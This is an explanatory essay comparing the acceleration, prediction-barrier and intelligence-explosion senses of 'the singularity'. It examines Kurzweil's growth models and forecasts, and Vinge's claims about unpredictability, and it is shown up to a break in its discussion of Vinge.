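# Are the Three Meanings of "the Singularity" Compatible? Accelerating Change, the Prediction Barrier and Self-Improving Intelligence

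## Three claims under one name, and what it would mean for them to be compatible

The technological singularity, often just "the singularity", is a hypothetical turning point at which technology changes human life beyond recognition. Writers who expect one disagree about what it consists of. For the inventor Ray Kurzweil, it is the outcome of ever faster technological change. For Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, it is the arrival of minds greater than human, after which nobody today can foresee what will happen. Other writers follow the statistician I. J. Good, who expected that machines able to design better machines would set off a runaway growth of intelligence. Singularity theorists disagree about whether these three claims are parts of one claim, independent of one another, or rivals.

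### The history of the word

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics. The SF Encyclopedia explains that in mathematics it is a point where an equation tends towards infinity and stops giving meaningful results. The function 1/x has a singularity at x = 0, because its value grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero and is undefined at zero. In physics, there is a singularity at the centre of a black hole, where models compress the whole mass into a vanishingly small volume. From the start, then, writers could use the metaphor for either a quantity that grows without limit or a model that breaks down.

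The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word "singularity" to human history in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of his friend. He recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how technology was advancing faster and faster. It seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing, so it is unclear which of them chose the word. His account includes accelerating progress and a break in history, but not thinking machines.

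In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) already expected an "explosion" once people had a machine good enough to design a better one. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) gave the argument the form that later writers quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good did not use the word "singularity" in this argument, but he wrote that the explosion "will transform society in an unimaginable way", which hints at both of the other senses.

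Vinge connected the word "singularity" with intelligent machines. He told the magazine *Locus* in 2001 that he had first spoken of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a short piece in the magazine *Omni*, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the passage reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a turning point that nobody can see past. He compared it to the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole, borrowing the idea of a breakdown from physics but not the idea of infinity. The meaning had begun to shift by 1989, when Marc Stiegler, in a story in *Analog*, credited the idea to Vinge but explained it as a time when technology changes too fast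 for people to keep up.

Later authors argue over *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which Vinge (1993) presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993. Vinge quoted both Ulam and Good and distanced himself from both. He thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it there would only be a glut of technical riches. He thought Good had described the runaway growth of intelligence but had not followed up its most disturbing consequences. Yet Vinge drew on all the older material. He opened with the acceleration of progress, named superhuman intelligence as the cause of the coming change, and expected that intelligence to create still greater intelligence on a shorter time scale. He then called the event a singularity because it is a point where "our models must be discarded". Kurzweil's sense, Good's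 sense and Vinge's own all appear within a few paragraphs of the essay.

Kurzweil returned the emphasis to the speed of change, roughly as Ulam had it. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) complained that people expect the future to resemble the present because they overlook exponential trends. He expected machine intelligence to surpass human intelligence within a few decades, but he used "the Singularity" to mean the resulting change, which would be rapid and profound enough to rupture human history. Kurzweil (2005) expanded the case into a book, *The Singularity Is Near*. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) defined the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and far-reaching that it alters human existence irreversibly. That definition doesn't mention superhuman intelligence, and it describes a period rather than the point Vinge had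 described.

Meanwhile, people also began to apply the word to Good's argument. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in *The Singularity* that people now often use "singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and artificial intelligence, lists several meanings and notes that people on the site mostly use this one.

### The three claims

Kurzweil makes the acceleration claim, which is that technological change speeds up until it transforms human life. Anyone who accepts this claim must believe that the pattern has held through history and will continue. The claim is about technology in general, so a person could accept it without having an opinion about machine minds.

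Vinge's prediction-barrier claim is that earlier ways of forecasting the future fail once superhuman intelligence exists. It is about what people can know, and it leaves open how fast anything will happen after that.

Good's self-improvement claim is that machines that can design better machines start a feedback loop that carries intelligence far past the human level. This is a causal claim, and it doesn't depend on a long historical trend because the loop begins only when the first capable machine exists.

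### Two ways of dividing the meanings

Serious efforts to sort out the meanings began when the economist Robin Hanson organised *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). Hanson thought that conversations about Vinge's idea ranged too widely to examine anything properly, so he invited 34 people, including Good, to comment on it. Thirteen sent comments, Vinge replied, and the discussion then moved to an open mailing list for two weeks.

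One of the thirteen was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who pointed out that authors used the word for different things and that a single author sometimes did so too. More and Vita-More (2013), in *The Transhumanist Reader*, reprinted his comment, in which he separates three items:

- Verticality: a point in time at which technological development becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
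- Unpredictability: a point in time beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what they can deduce directly from physics.

Bostrom thought that Vinge believed all three, but could not tell whether all three belonged to Vinge's definition.

In the same exchange, which More and Vita-More reprint, the writer Damien Broderick reports another three-way division by Anders Sandberg, a researcher on human enhancement. Sandberg distinguished a "Transcension", in which people become something more than human and unknowable; a prediction horizon; and an "Inflexion Point", where the curve of progress stops steepening and begins to level off. Only the prediction horizon has a clear counterpart on Bostrom's list.

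Nine years after Bostrom, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) divided the field by argument instead of by event. The magazine Reason (2007) reported his three "schools" in July, and he set them out himself in September. He rejected the inflection point, which an old FAQ of the Extropians, an early transhumanist group, had offered as the meaning of the word. He objected that marking a point on a curve does not by itself give anyone a reason to believe in it or show what would follow from it. A school of thought needs premises and a conclusion, and each of his schools has them, in a modest core version and an ambitious strong version.

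| School | Core version | Strong version | Advocates Yudkowsky lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change (the acceleration claim) | Technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up. People who expect as much change ahead as they have seen behind them expect too little. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can date new technologies, artificial intelligence included, with fair precision. | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
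| Event Horizon (the prediction-barrier claim) | Human brains have produced all progress so far. Technology will shortly improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind and be stranger than most science fiction. | Only a mind at least as smart as a superhuman one could know what it would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion (the self-improvement claim) | Intelligence is the source of technology. If technology creates minds smarter than any human, those minds can improve intelligence further, which closes a loop. | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges to superintelligence before it hits physical limits. | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

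Bostrom's list differs from Yudkowsky's at every item, though the two look interchangeable. Bostrom's unpredictability is close to the strong version of Yudkowsky's Event Horizon, but nothing on Bostrom's list matches the core version, which claims only that the future will be stranger than people imagine. Verticality, also from Bostrom's list, is a moment of extremely fast change, whereas Yudkowsky's Accelerating Change is a pattern over centuries. Change could speed up for a very long time before reaching such a moment, and a sudden burst could produce one without a long trend before it.

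The widest gap is between Superintelligence and Intelligence Explosion. Bostrom's item is the existence of a superhuman machine, while Yudkowsky's is a loop of self-improvement that might produce one. If human engineers built a superhuman machine through decades of ordinary work, and its design then proved too hard for it to improve, Superintelligence would have come true without the loop. Bostrom considered a route of this sort, in which engineers copy outstanding human brains into computers and run them at higher speed. The loop could also run without producing superintelligence, if machines improved their successors a little each time but stalled before any became superhuman.

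Bostrom's wording is also narrower than Vinge's, because it covers only artificial intelligence. Vinge listed computer networks, close links between people and computers, and improvements to human biology as other routes to superhuman intelligence, and Yudkowsky also allows for people with computer interfaces in their brains. This report follows Yudkowsky's division into acceleration, prediction-barrier and self-improvement claims because Bostrom's list leaves out the self-improvement loop, and with it Good's argument.

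### Consistent, implied, likelier, excluded

Alongside his table, Yudkowsky wrote that the three core claims "support each other", while the strong claims "tend to contradict each other". Claims can also be related in other ways, and much of the disagreement over the singularity depends on which relation someone has in mind.

Two claims are consistent if both can be true at once. "The bakery opens at seven" and "the baker has a dog" are consistent, though neither has any bearing on the other. Consistency is a weak requirement, and showing that two claims meet it gives no reason to believe either.

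One claim implies another if the first cannot be true without the second. "Maria has a daughter" implies "Maria is a parent", but the reverse does not hold, since Maria might have only sons. Two claims imply one another when neither can be true alone, as with "Tom is older than Ann" and "Ann is younger than Tom", which state the same fact. People who treat the singularity as a single idea with several aspects need its three claims to come close to implying one another.

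One claim can also make another more likely without guaranteeing it. A wet street in the morning is evidence that it rained overnight, although a cleaning lorry may have wet it instead. This relation is always mutual, so if rain makes a wet street more likely, a wet street also makes rain more likely. This relation is the most natural reading of what Yudkowsky means by "support".

Finally, two claims exclude one another if they cannot both be true, as with "the train left at 8:00" and "the same train left at 8:15". Both may still be false, because the train may never have run.

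Two compatible claims can become incompatible when one is made more precise. Suppose Nina says that the eight o'clock train will leave before noon, and Omar says that it will leave late. Both may be right. If Nina instead says that it will leave at exactly eight, they cannot both be right. The core and strong versions of a claim can differ in the same way, so whether Kurzweil and Vinge are compatible depends on which version of each is meant.

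It is also not enough to test the claims two at a time. A car with two seats can carry any two of Ann, Ben and Carl, but not all three. Asserting all three singularity claims means asserting their conjunction, the statement that every one of them is true, and a conjunction can be no more probable than its least probable member. If three claims each have a probability of one half and are independent, the probability that all are true is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. If they support one another strongly enough, it can be as high as one half. If any two exclude each other, it is zero.

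Much therefore depends on Yudkowsky's thesis, but he argues for only part of it and gives one example. A forecaster takes Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, extends it past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, and draws conclusions about the year 2099. This conflicts with the strong version of Event Horizon, because the forecaster is trying to outguess a superhuman mind. It also conflicts with the strong version of Intelligence Explosion, because progress would by then run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and outpace the old curve.

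Both contradictions are between a curve like Kurzweil's and another claim, and both depend on how far the forecaster extends the curve. Someone who used it only to date the arrival of smarter-than-human machines would not yet have made the mistake that Yudkowsky describes.

Yudkowsky offers no argument that the remaining pair, absolute unpredictability and the runaway, conflict. One could begin by noting that anyone who says intelligence will surge until it nears physical limits is predicting something about the world after superhuman minds appear. Whether the two claims then contradict each other depends on how literally one takes the word "absolutely". Yudkowsky may have had some doubt about this, since he says only that the strong claims "tend to" conflict.

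He does not argue that the core claims support each other either, though they suggest how the argument would go. If advances in technology speed up further advances, a technology that improves on human intelligence is more likely to come soon. If it comes, the improved minds can work on improving minds, and if they do, the world is more likely to become very strange. Each step makes the next more likely but does not guarantee it. For example, progress in medicine, energy and transport might accelerate for centuries while intelligence stayed at its current level.

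### Disagreeing about the word and disagreeing about the world

Some disputes over the singularity would remain even if everyone agreed on what was going to happen. Bostrom asked whether, if Verticality and Superintelligence came true but Unpredictability failed, there would have been no singularity or one whose nature Vinge had misunderstood. He called this "a purely verbal question", though one worth clearing up so that people do not talk past each other. The argument over whether Pluto is a planet is also verbal, since both sides agree about Pluto's size and orbit. Whether an undiscovered planet orbits the Sun beyond Neptune is a factual question that only observation can answer.

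A practical test is to describe a case without using the word "singularity" and see whether any disagreement remains. Imagine a century of rapid technical progress in which nobody builds a mind greater than a human one. If the progress were fast enough to alter human existence permanently, it would meet Kurzweil's 2006 definition but not Vinge's 1993 definition. Bostrom considered a world with advanced nanotechnology and no superintelligence, and although he expected very fast progress there, he did not think it would amount to a singularity. Without the word, the three men need not disagree about the imagined century, though they may still disagree about the factual question of how likely it is.

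Which meaning came first is also a question about words. Yudkowsky believes Vinge coined the term and treats his meaning as the original, but Ulam's obituary of von Neumann had linked the term to accelerating technology 25 years before the *Omni* piece. Neither answer would make Vinge's forecast or Kurzweil's more likely to come true.

People can also agree in words only. Suppose one person expects computing to follow its familiar curve to the end of the century, while another expects machines to redesign themselves and leave that curve behind within a few years of matching human beings. Both will say that the singularity is coming, but their forecasts can't both be right. Yudkowsky calls the mixture that results when people combine the schools "Singularity paste".

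## Kurzweil's claim: technological change accelerates along a predictable curve

Kurzweil's 2006 definition closely follows the one in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, where he forecast change "so rapid, its impact so deep" that it would permanently transform human life. The definition combines a claim about the speed of technological change with a claim about its effect on people, and nearly all of his evidence concerns the speed.

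An example from Kurzweil's 2001 essay shows that a technology's growth rate isn't enough to predict its impact. During the 1980s the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 computers in two years, and hardly anyone noticed. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million in two years, and the public noticed. The growth rate was the same, but the network had become big enough to matter to ordinary people. A forecaster couldn't have worked out from the growth rate how big it had to be.

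Kurzweil tries to close the gap with what he calls the "knee of the curve", the stage at which exponential growth becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. But an exponential curve has no knee, because it grows by the same percentage every year. The place where it seems to turn upwards depends on the scale of the graph. In *The Singularity Myth*, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2006) drew the same exponential curve at four different vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7.

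To say when human life will change, then, Kurzweil needs premises about what machines of a given power can do. He dates the Singularity to 2045 because he expects the computing capacity built that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human brains today. But that capacity will transform human life only if someone also writes the software and people use the machines. Kurzweil accepted the point about software in 2001, when he called brain-scale hardware necessary but not sufficient. He expected the software to come mainly from scanning and copying the human brain.

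### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases the growth curve on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the thesis that each stage of an evolutionary process speeds up the next. He applies it to both living things and technology because he regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution by other means.

In Kurzweil's account, technological change accelerates because each generation of tools shortens the work on the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. Engineers now design new computers on existing ones, which work out many of the details. Kurzweil sees the same pattern in biology, where DNA preserved a record of evolution's successful experiments. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, but the main body plans of animals appeared within tens of millions.

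Kurzweil calls a single technological method a paradigm, and says that its progress follows an S-curve, slow at first, then rapid, then level as the method nears its limits. *celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020), a selection of essays he made for the book's fifteenth anniversary, explains why he doesn't expect overall progress to level off too. As a paradigm matures, pressure builds for a replacement and research money flows towards it. For example, by the time engineers could shrink vacuum tubes no further, around 1960, transistors had already found a market in portable radios. The replacement starts a new S-curve near the top of the old one, so the series as a whole can keep rising exponentially even though each curve flattens.

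Computing is his main case. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines used five successive paradigms: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's Law describes only the last. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but Kurzweil's points curved upwards because the doubling time was shrinking. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years before 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

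He attributes the upward bend to another feedback loop. As computers become more useful for their price, people spend more on making and improving them, so the industry grows while its devices get better.

### From exponential to double exponential

Kurzweil turned this account into a small mathematical model. Let V be the power of computers per unit of cost, and W the world's knowledge of how to build them. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to power, because better computers help people to learn faster:

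V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. The growth of knowledge is proportional to the knowledge that already exists, and the solution is an ordinary exponential:

W(t) = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t)

Its doubling time never changes, so this version cannot explain the upward bend. Kurzweil therefore adds the resources that society devotes to computing, N, and assumes that they grow exponentially too, as N(t) = N₀ exp(kt). Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to the power of each machine multiplied by the resources behind it:

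dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂N₀ exp(kt) W

Dividing both sides by W gives the percentage rate of growth, which is c₁c₂N₀ exp(kt). This rate now rises exponentially itself. Integrating it from time zero gives

W(t) = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂N₀/k)(exp(kt) − 1)]

This pattern is called double exponential growth because the exponent itself now grows exponentially. Suppose that knowledge initially grows at 10 per cent a year and resources double every 20 years. The growth rate of knowledge will be 20 per cent after 20 years and 40 per cent after 40, and its doubling time will fall from about seven years to three and a half and then to less than two. The doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so W is finite at every date.

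The solution that Kurzweil printed in 2001 is different. He wrote V = Ca(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), and by the ordinary rules for powers the two t's multiply, which leaves an exponent proportional to t². In that formula the growth rate rises by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage, so it isn't a double exponential. The slip does little harm, because the formula that he fitted to the 49 machines is a true one:

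calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil's curve for the computing power that $1,000 buys has a doubling time of about four years in 1900 and 1.2 years in 2000, with the growth rate doubling every 57 years. He put the human brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second and used the curve to predict that $1,000 would buy that much around 2023 and the capacity of all human brains together around 2049.

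The weakest assumption is the one about N. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg asks why resources should grow at a fixed rate when greater knowledge would presumably make society richer and let it spend more. If W affected N at all, the equations would reach infinity at a definite date. Kurzweil derived such solutions himself in an appendix to the 2005 book. As Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) note in *The singularity as a phase transition*, he dismissed them because he found it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge" in a world of finite matter and energy. That is a sound reason to expect such growth to break down before that date, but not to think that growth must follow a double exponential until then.

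### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

Kurzweil says that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. From this he concludes that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, which is his most famous number.

If the rate doubles every ten years, then t years after 2000 it is 2^(t/10) times the starting rate. Integrating that expression from 0 to 100 gives the century's total progress, which is (10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,800 years at the 2000 rate. Getting near 20,000 requires counting each whole decade at the rate it reaches only at its end. The first decade counts as 10 × 2 years, the second as 10 × 4, and the tenth as 10 × 1,024, for a total of 20,460. Two other figures in the same chapter also fit this method.

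| Quantity | By integration | Each decade at its closing rate | Kurzweil's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in the 21st century, in years at the 2000 rate | about 14,800 | 20,460 | about 20,000 |
| Progress in the 20th century, in years at the 2000 rate | 14.4 | 20 | about 20 |
| Calendar years after 2000 needed for a century of progress | 30 | 25 | 25 |

The overstatement is modest and does not affect his comparison between the centuries. By either method, progress in the twenty-first century is 1,024 times that in the twentieth, close to the factor of a thousand he gives.

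A bigger difficulty is that nobody has a way to measure "a year of progress" across medicine, transport, farming and computing together, as one can measure computing speed in calculations per second. Kurzweil's claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade is his estimate of how quickly major new methods arrive and spread, and it depends on which methods one counts as major.

### What would refute it

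Holding the acceleration claim in Kurzweil's form means accepting at least four things.

In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would remain finite, though extreme enough to look vertical. No observation could show an infinite quantity, so this claim has to be tested indirectly. Evidence that technology follows a curve that would reach infinity at a fixed date, and that some breakdown will interrupt it, would count against the claim.

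Kurzweil also holds that growth is continuous. He said in 2001 that there would be no mathematical rupture, only the appearance of one to unenhanced people. A sudden leap far above the curve would refute this, and so would a long stagnation between one paradigm and the next. But he never says how long a pause would count against the law, so a defender can wait indefinitely for the next S-curve. His fitted formula is easier to test, because a decade in which computing per dollar failed to double even once would refute it.

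People can work out in advance when the curve will reach certain thresholds. Kurzweil expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity to arrive in 2045. The earlier prediction has an unusually clear test, because in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, judges hold two-hour conversations with a computer and several people, and the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The 2045 prediction has no comparable test. One could check whether computing had reached the predicted level, but Kurzweil offers no measure of when human life has changed deeply enough to count as the Singularity.

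Finally, Kurzweil predicts that people and machines will merge. In 2005 he described the Singularity as the culmination of that merger, after which there would be no distinction between the two. If machines far surpassed people but people stayed biological, this part of his forecast would be wrong, even if every growth curve continued as he predicted.

Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) but made the merger of humans and machines central to the Singularity. He uses the term there for the point at which people connect their brains to computers in the cloud and multiply their intelligence millions of times. This definition is easier to test than one based on a deep impact on human life, but it ties the word to one technology. He has also loosened the 2029 forecast a little. Soon after the book came out, he told the *Guardian* that AI might still trail the best people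 at a few skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays, for a few years after 2029.

### The forecasting record

If technological change follows a predictable curve, Kurzweil's predictions should be accurate, and he has published enough of them to check. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and judged 86 per cent of them correct or essentially correct.

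IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* disputes the value of such scores, arguing mainly that most of his predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". For example, he had forecast that computers would disappear by 2010. This was literally false, but it could be read loosely to mean that digital devices would become smaller, smarter and more popular, which few people doubted.

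Kurzweil's numerical forecasts are less open to dispute. In 2001 he expected supercomputers to reach his figure for the brain, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, by 2010. The fastest machine at the end of that year reached about an eighth of that speed. The record passed his figure in 2013, three years late, which is a small error for a quantity that grows so fast. His forecast that $1,000 would buy the same computing power by 2023 was further off. Nvidia's leading consumer graphics card of the time, the RTX 4090, cost about $1,600 and performed roughly 8 × 10¹³ standard 32-bit operations a second. Adjusted for price, that was about 400 times less than he predicted. Counting the lower-precision arithmetic used in neural networks narrows the gap, but it remains more than tenfold. Computing continued to improve exponentially, but more slowly than the double exponential he predicted.

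Kurzweil's predictions outside computing have often been far too early. In one of the reissued essays, from about 2001, he predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. American life expectancy rose by less than two years over the following decade. At a conference in 2003, the biologist James Watson guessed that in fifty years there would be drugs that let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil answered that they would arrive in five to ten years. They did not, and the successful weight-loss drugs that came later work largely by reducing appetite.

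Kurzweil's forecasts tend to be most accurate when they predict a quantity of computing, and least accurate when they predict effects on people that also depend on laboratory research, clinical trials and human biology. This difference matters because he defines the Singularity by both the pace of technological change and its impact.

### Choosing the milestones

Kurzweil relies on lists of milestones for his claim that *all* technology has been accelerating since life began. The milestones range from the first cells to the personal computer. He plots the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago it happened, and the gaps shrink steadily towards the present. He presents 15 independent lists that show the same trend.

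Most of the data came from Modis, who had collected them for his own articles and was unimpressed by what Kurzweil did with them. One list had no dates, so Modis supplied them. Another consisted of his own guesses. The other lists had influenced both those dates and those guesses. One source was a homework assignment that a biology professor had posted online. According to Modis, Kurzweil then reached 15 lists by adding one that was the average of 13 of the others. An average of existing lists will agree with them and adds no evidence.

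Better lists might not solve the underlying problem. People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, so any list of important events will tend to cluster near the present. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis recalls someone telling him that he should have included Facebook, as an event no less important than the internet, and he wonders whether anyone will have heard of either in a thousand years. He concedes that this bias alone could produce the whole pattern. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier had similarly asked whether such charts were "connect-the-dots" with an arbitrary choice of dots.

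Extending the milestone chart into the future also implies infinitely many milestones in a finite time. If the first gap is eight years and each later gap is half as long as the one before, they all fit into 16 years. When Modis fitted an exponential to his milestones, it placed the next ones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change shortly afterwards. Kurzweil doesn't accept this extrapolation. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (Kurzweil, 2006), he replied to a similar criticism from the writer Kevin Kelly that his use of "singularity" does not imply a point of infinity. He holds that the milestone charts show only that change has accelerated in the past, and that nobody should extend their lines.

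The reply preserves his commitment to finite growth but narrows the evidence for his forecast. If the milestones cannot support a forecast, it has to rest on measurements of particular technologies, which cover about a century of mainly information technology instead of the whole history of life.

### S-curves and the next exciting quantity

Modis objects more generally that nothing grows exponentially for long. Natural growth follows a logistic curve, in which the rate depends both on how much growth has happened, X, and on how much remains before a ceiling, M. The equation is dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M). While X is small the bracket is close to 1 and growth looks exponential, but as X approaches M the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops.

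Modis tries to estimate the ceiling. He picks out the moment when American oil production, world population and transistors per chip each seemed to explode, and finds that each had by then reached between 3 and 28 per cent of its ceiling. He infers that a trend will grow less than a hundredfold from this point, its "knee". Kurzweil's graph puts supercomputers at 6 × 10²³ operations a second in 2045, so by this reasoning they could never reach 10²⁵, whereas Kurzweil expects 10⁵⁰ and beyond.

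This calculation is much weaker than the objection behind it. Modis shows that a knee is an artefact of the graph's scale, but then estimates how much growth is left using knees he placed by eye on three examples. At least one of his own ceilings has also proved too low. In 2012 he wrote that internet use in the United States had reached its limit at 72 per cent of the population, but it has since passed 90 per cent.

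Kurzweil's answer is the cascade, in which a new S-curve takes over from each old one. Modis responds that the whole cascade fits inside a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Kurzweil agrees that matter and energy set a final limit to computation, but thinks that civilisation will not approach it this century. So the two men disagree about how high the limit is. The early part of an S-curve gives very little information about that, though physics and engineering might settle it.

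Alexander Chislenko, a commentator in Hanson's 1998 exchange on Vinge, raised a concern about how people choose which quantity to track. He wrote that they once watched population growth until it slowed, then energy consumption until it slowed too, then expansion into space, and then computer memory and speed. He suspected that a quantity attracts the most attention just before it peaks, and that all of history then looks like preparation for that particular explosion. He considered extending a trend without understanding its mechanism only an exercise, like calculating when his son would be as tall as a giraffe if the boy kept doubling his height every five years.

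Kurzweil has a partial defence. He proposes a mechanism, and his computing chart measures calculations per second for a fixed sum of money across five technologies. He didn't switch to a new quantity whenever growth in the old one slowed. The defence fails for "technology" as a whole, because the forecaster has to choose what to plot. *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity Is Near*, a post on LessWrong, makes the same criticism of the 2005 book, which shows many rising curves but leaves out the many technologies that failed to follow the law.

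### Six technologies put to the test

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined whether growth within information technology has really been exponential. They used six historical series, which measured data storage, the capacity of communication lines and the speed of computation, each both in absolute terms and relative to cost. Five of the six series went back to the nineteenth century. The researchers kept only the record-breaking machines, so the series show the limit of what was possible at each date.

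They then fitted a family of curves whose shape depends on a parameter, λ. When λ is zero, growth is exponential. When it is positive, growth is slower than exponential, and when it is negative, growth is faster and doubling times shrink. In all six series λ was negative by a statistically significant margin, so progress had been too fast to fit a simple exponential.

This is the best independent support for the acceleration claim, but it supports Kurzweil's particular curve less strongly. Curves in the family with a negative λ reach infinity at a definite date, so Nagy and colleagues compared them with two alternatives that do not: Kurzweil's double exponential, and a pair of ordinary exponentials with a single change of pace between them. After a penalty for extra parameters, the pair of exponentials scored better than the curve that reaches infinity in five of the six series, while the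 double exponential scored worse than it in four. The differences were too small to establish which curve fits best.

The choice of curve matters for forecasting. If growth changed pace only once, perhaps around the Second World War, the growth rate is no longer rising and there is no second level of acceleration to extrapolate. A double exponential would keep accelerating smoothly, as Kurzweil says. A curve heading for infinity must break down before it gets there, which would end the continuity that his dates depend on. All of these curves lie close together over the period with data and diverge widely afterwards, so even with more than a century of measurements, a forecaster cannot tell which one to follow to 2045.

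## Vinge's claim: the future past superhuman intelligence cannot be predicted

Vinge thought that even a complete record of history may be a poor guide to the future once greater minds take over inventing, because human minds did all the inventing in that record. More years of measurements would help a forecaster choose between Kurzweil's growth curves, but they would not solve this problem. Vinge stated the claim in several ways over 25 years, and the versions differ in how much prediction they rule out.

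### From the black hole to "qualitatively less understandable"

In his 1983 *Omni* piece, Vinge made two separate claims, one about comprehension and one about forecasting. In the passage that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces, he wrote that the world "will pass far beyond our understanding". He also wrote that the coming change makes "realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible". As an example, he said that science fiction writers like himself who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

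Vinge's comparison with a black hole draws on both the singularity and the event horizon, which blurs two different problems. At the singularity inside a black hole, existing theory fails. The Long Now Foundation quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who wrote that "our ability to predict the future would break down" there. The event horizon is the boundary around the black hole, and light inside it cannot escape, so nobody outside can see in. Physicists might find a better theory and still be unable to look inside.

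In *Technological Singularity*, a version of his NASA essay, Vinge (1993) wrote that science-fiction writers "felt an opaque wall across the future". He wrote that they had once been able to place unimaginable things millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable in the near future. This is weak evidence about forecasting, because a novelist needs characters and motives that readers can follow, while a forecaster may only want to know whether energy use will rise.

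He worded the claim most boldly two years later, in a *Wired* interview included in an Elon University database of predictions. He called his vision "very narrow" but said he used the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

Vinge reduced his position to two statements when he answered the commentators in Hanson's 1998 exchange. He said that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". "Less understandable" is a weaker claim than "completely unknowable", because it leaves room for people to understand a good deal.

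Vinge also denied, in replies to three commentators, that anything would become infinite. He liked the word for its use in mathematical modelling, where it marks a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description is needed. This reading is milder than the image of an opaque wall, because it implies that some other description would work. One of the three commentators, Peter McCluskey, suggested "the transcendence" as a better name. Vinge agreed that the hint of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of "singularity", but noted that "the transcendence" had religious associations.

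Vinge did not keep to the cautious wording of 1998. In *Superhuman Imagination*, a 2007 interview with Reason, he said that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to people "as opera is to a flatworm". Brand's *Vernor Vinge*, a summary of a talk from the same year, also has him calling the other side of the transformation "unknowable", though the word may be Brand's. In a March 2008 conversation, published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge placed himself "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people. So in the 1998 restatement he was probably limiting himself to the part of his view that he thought he could defend, rather than changing his mind.

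### Four things the barrier might be

On the most modest reading of the barrier, people cannot predict the details of the future. They can describe a range of possible futures but cannot say which will happen, and the range widens the further ahead they look. In *Incomprehensible Minds*, a post to the Extropians' mailing list, Hanson (1998) wrote that the ability to predict "fades out into a fog of possibilities", as it usually does. People cannot predict the result of an election ten years away for the same reason. If Vinge meant only this, superhuman minds would make prediction harder without adding a new kind of obstacle.

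On a stronger reading of Vinge's claim, people would be unable to understand the new world even while watching it. Prediction and understanding can each occur without the other. A dog that sees its owner pick up the lead can predict a walk without understanding why the owner is free on Saturdays. Someone who understands how a lottery works still can't predict which number will win.

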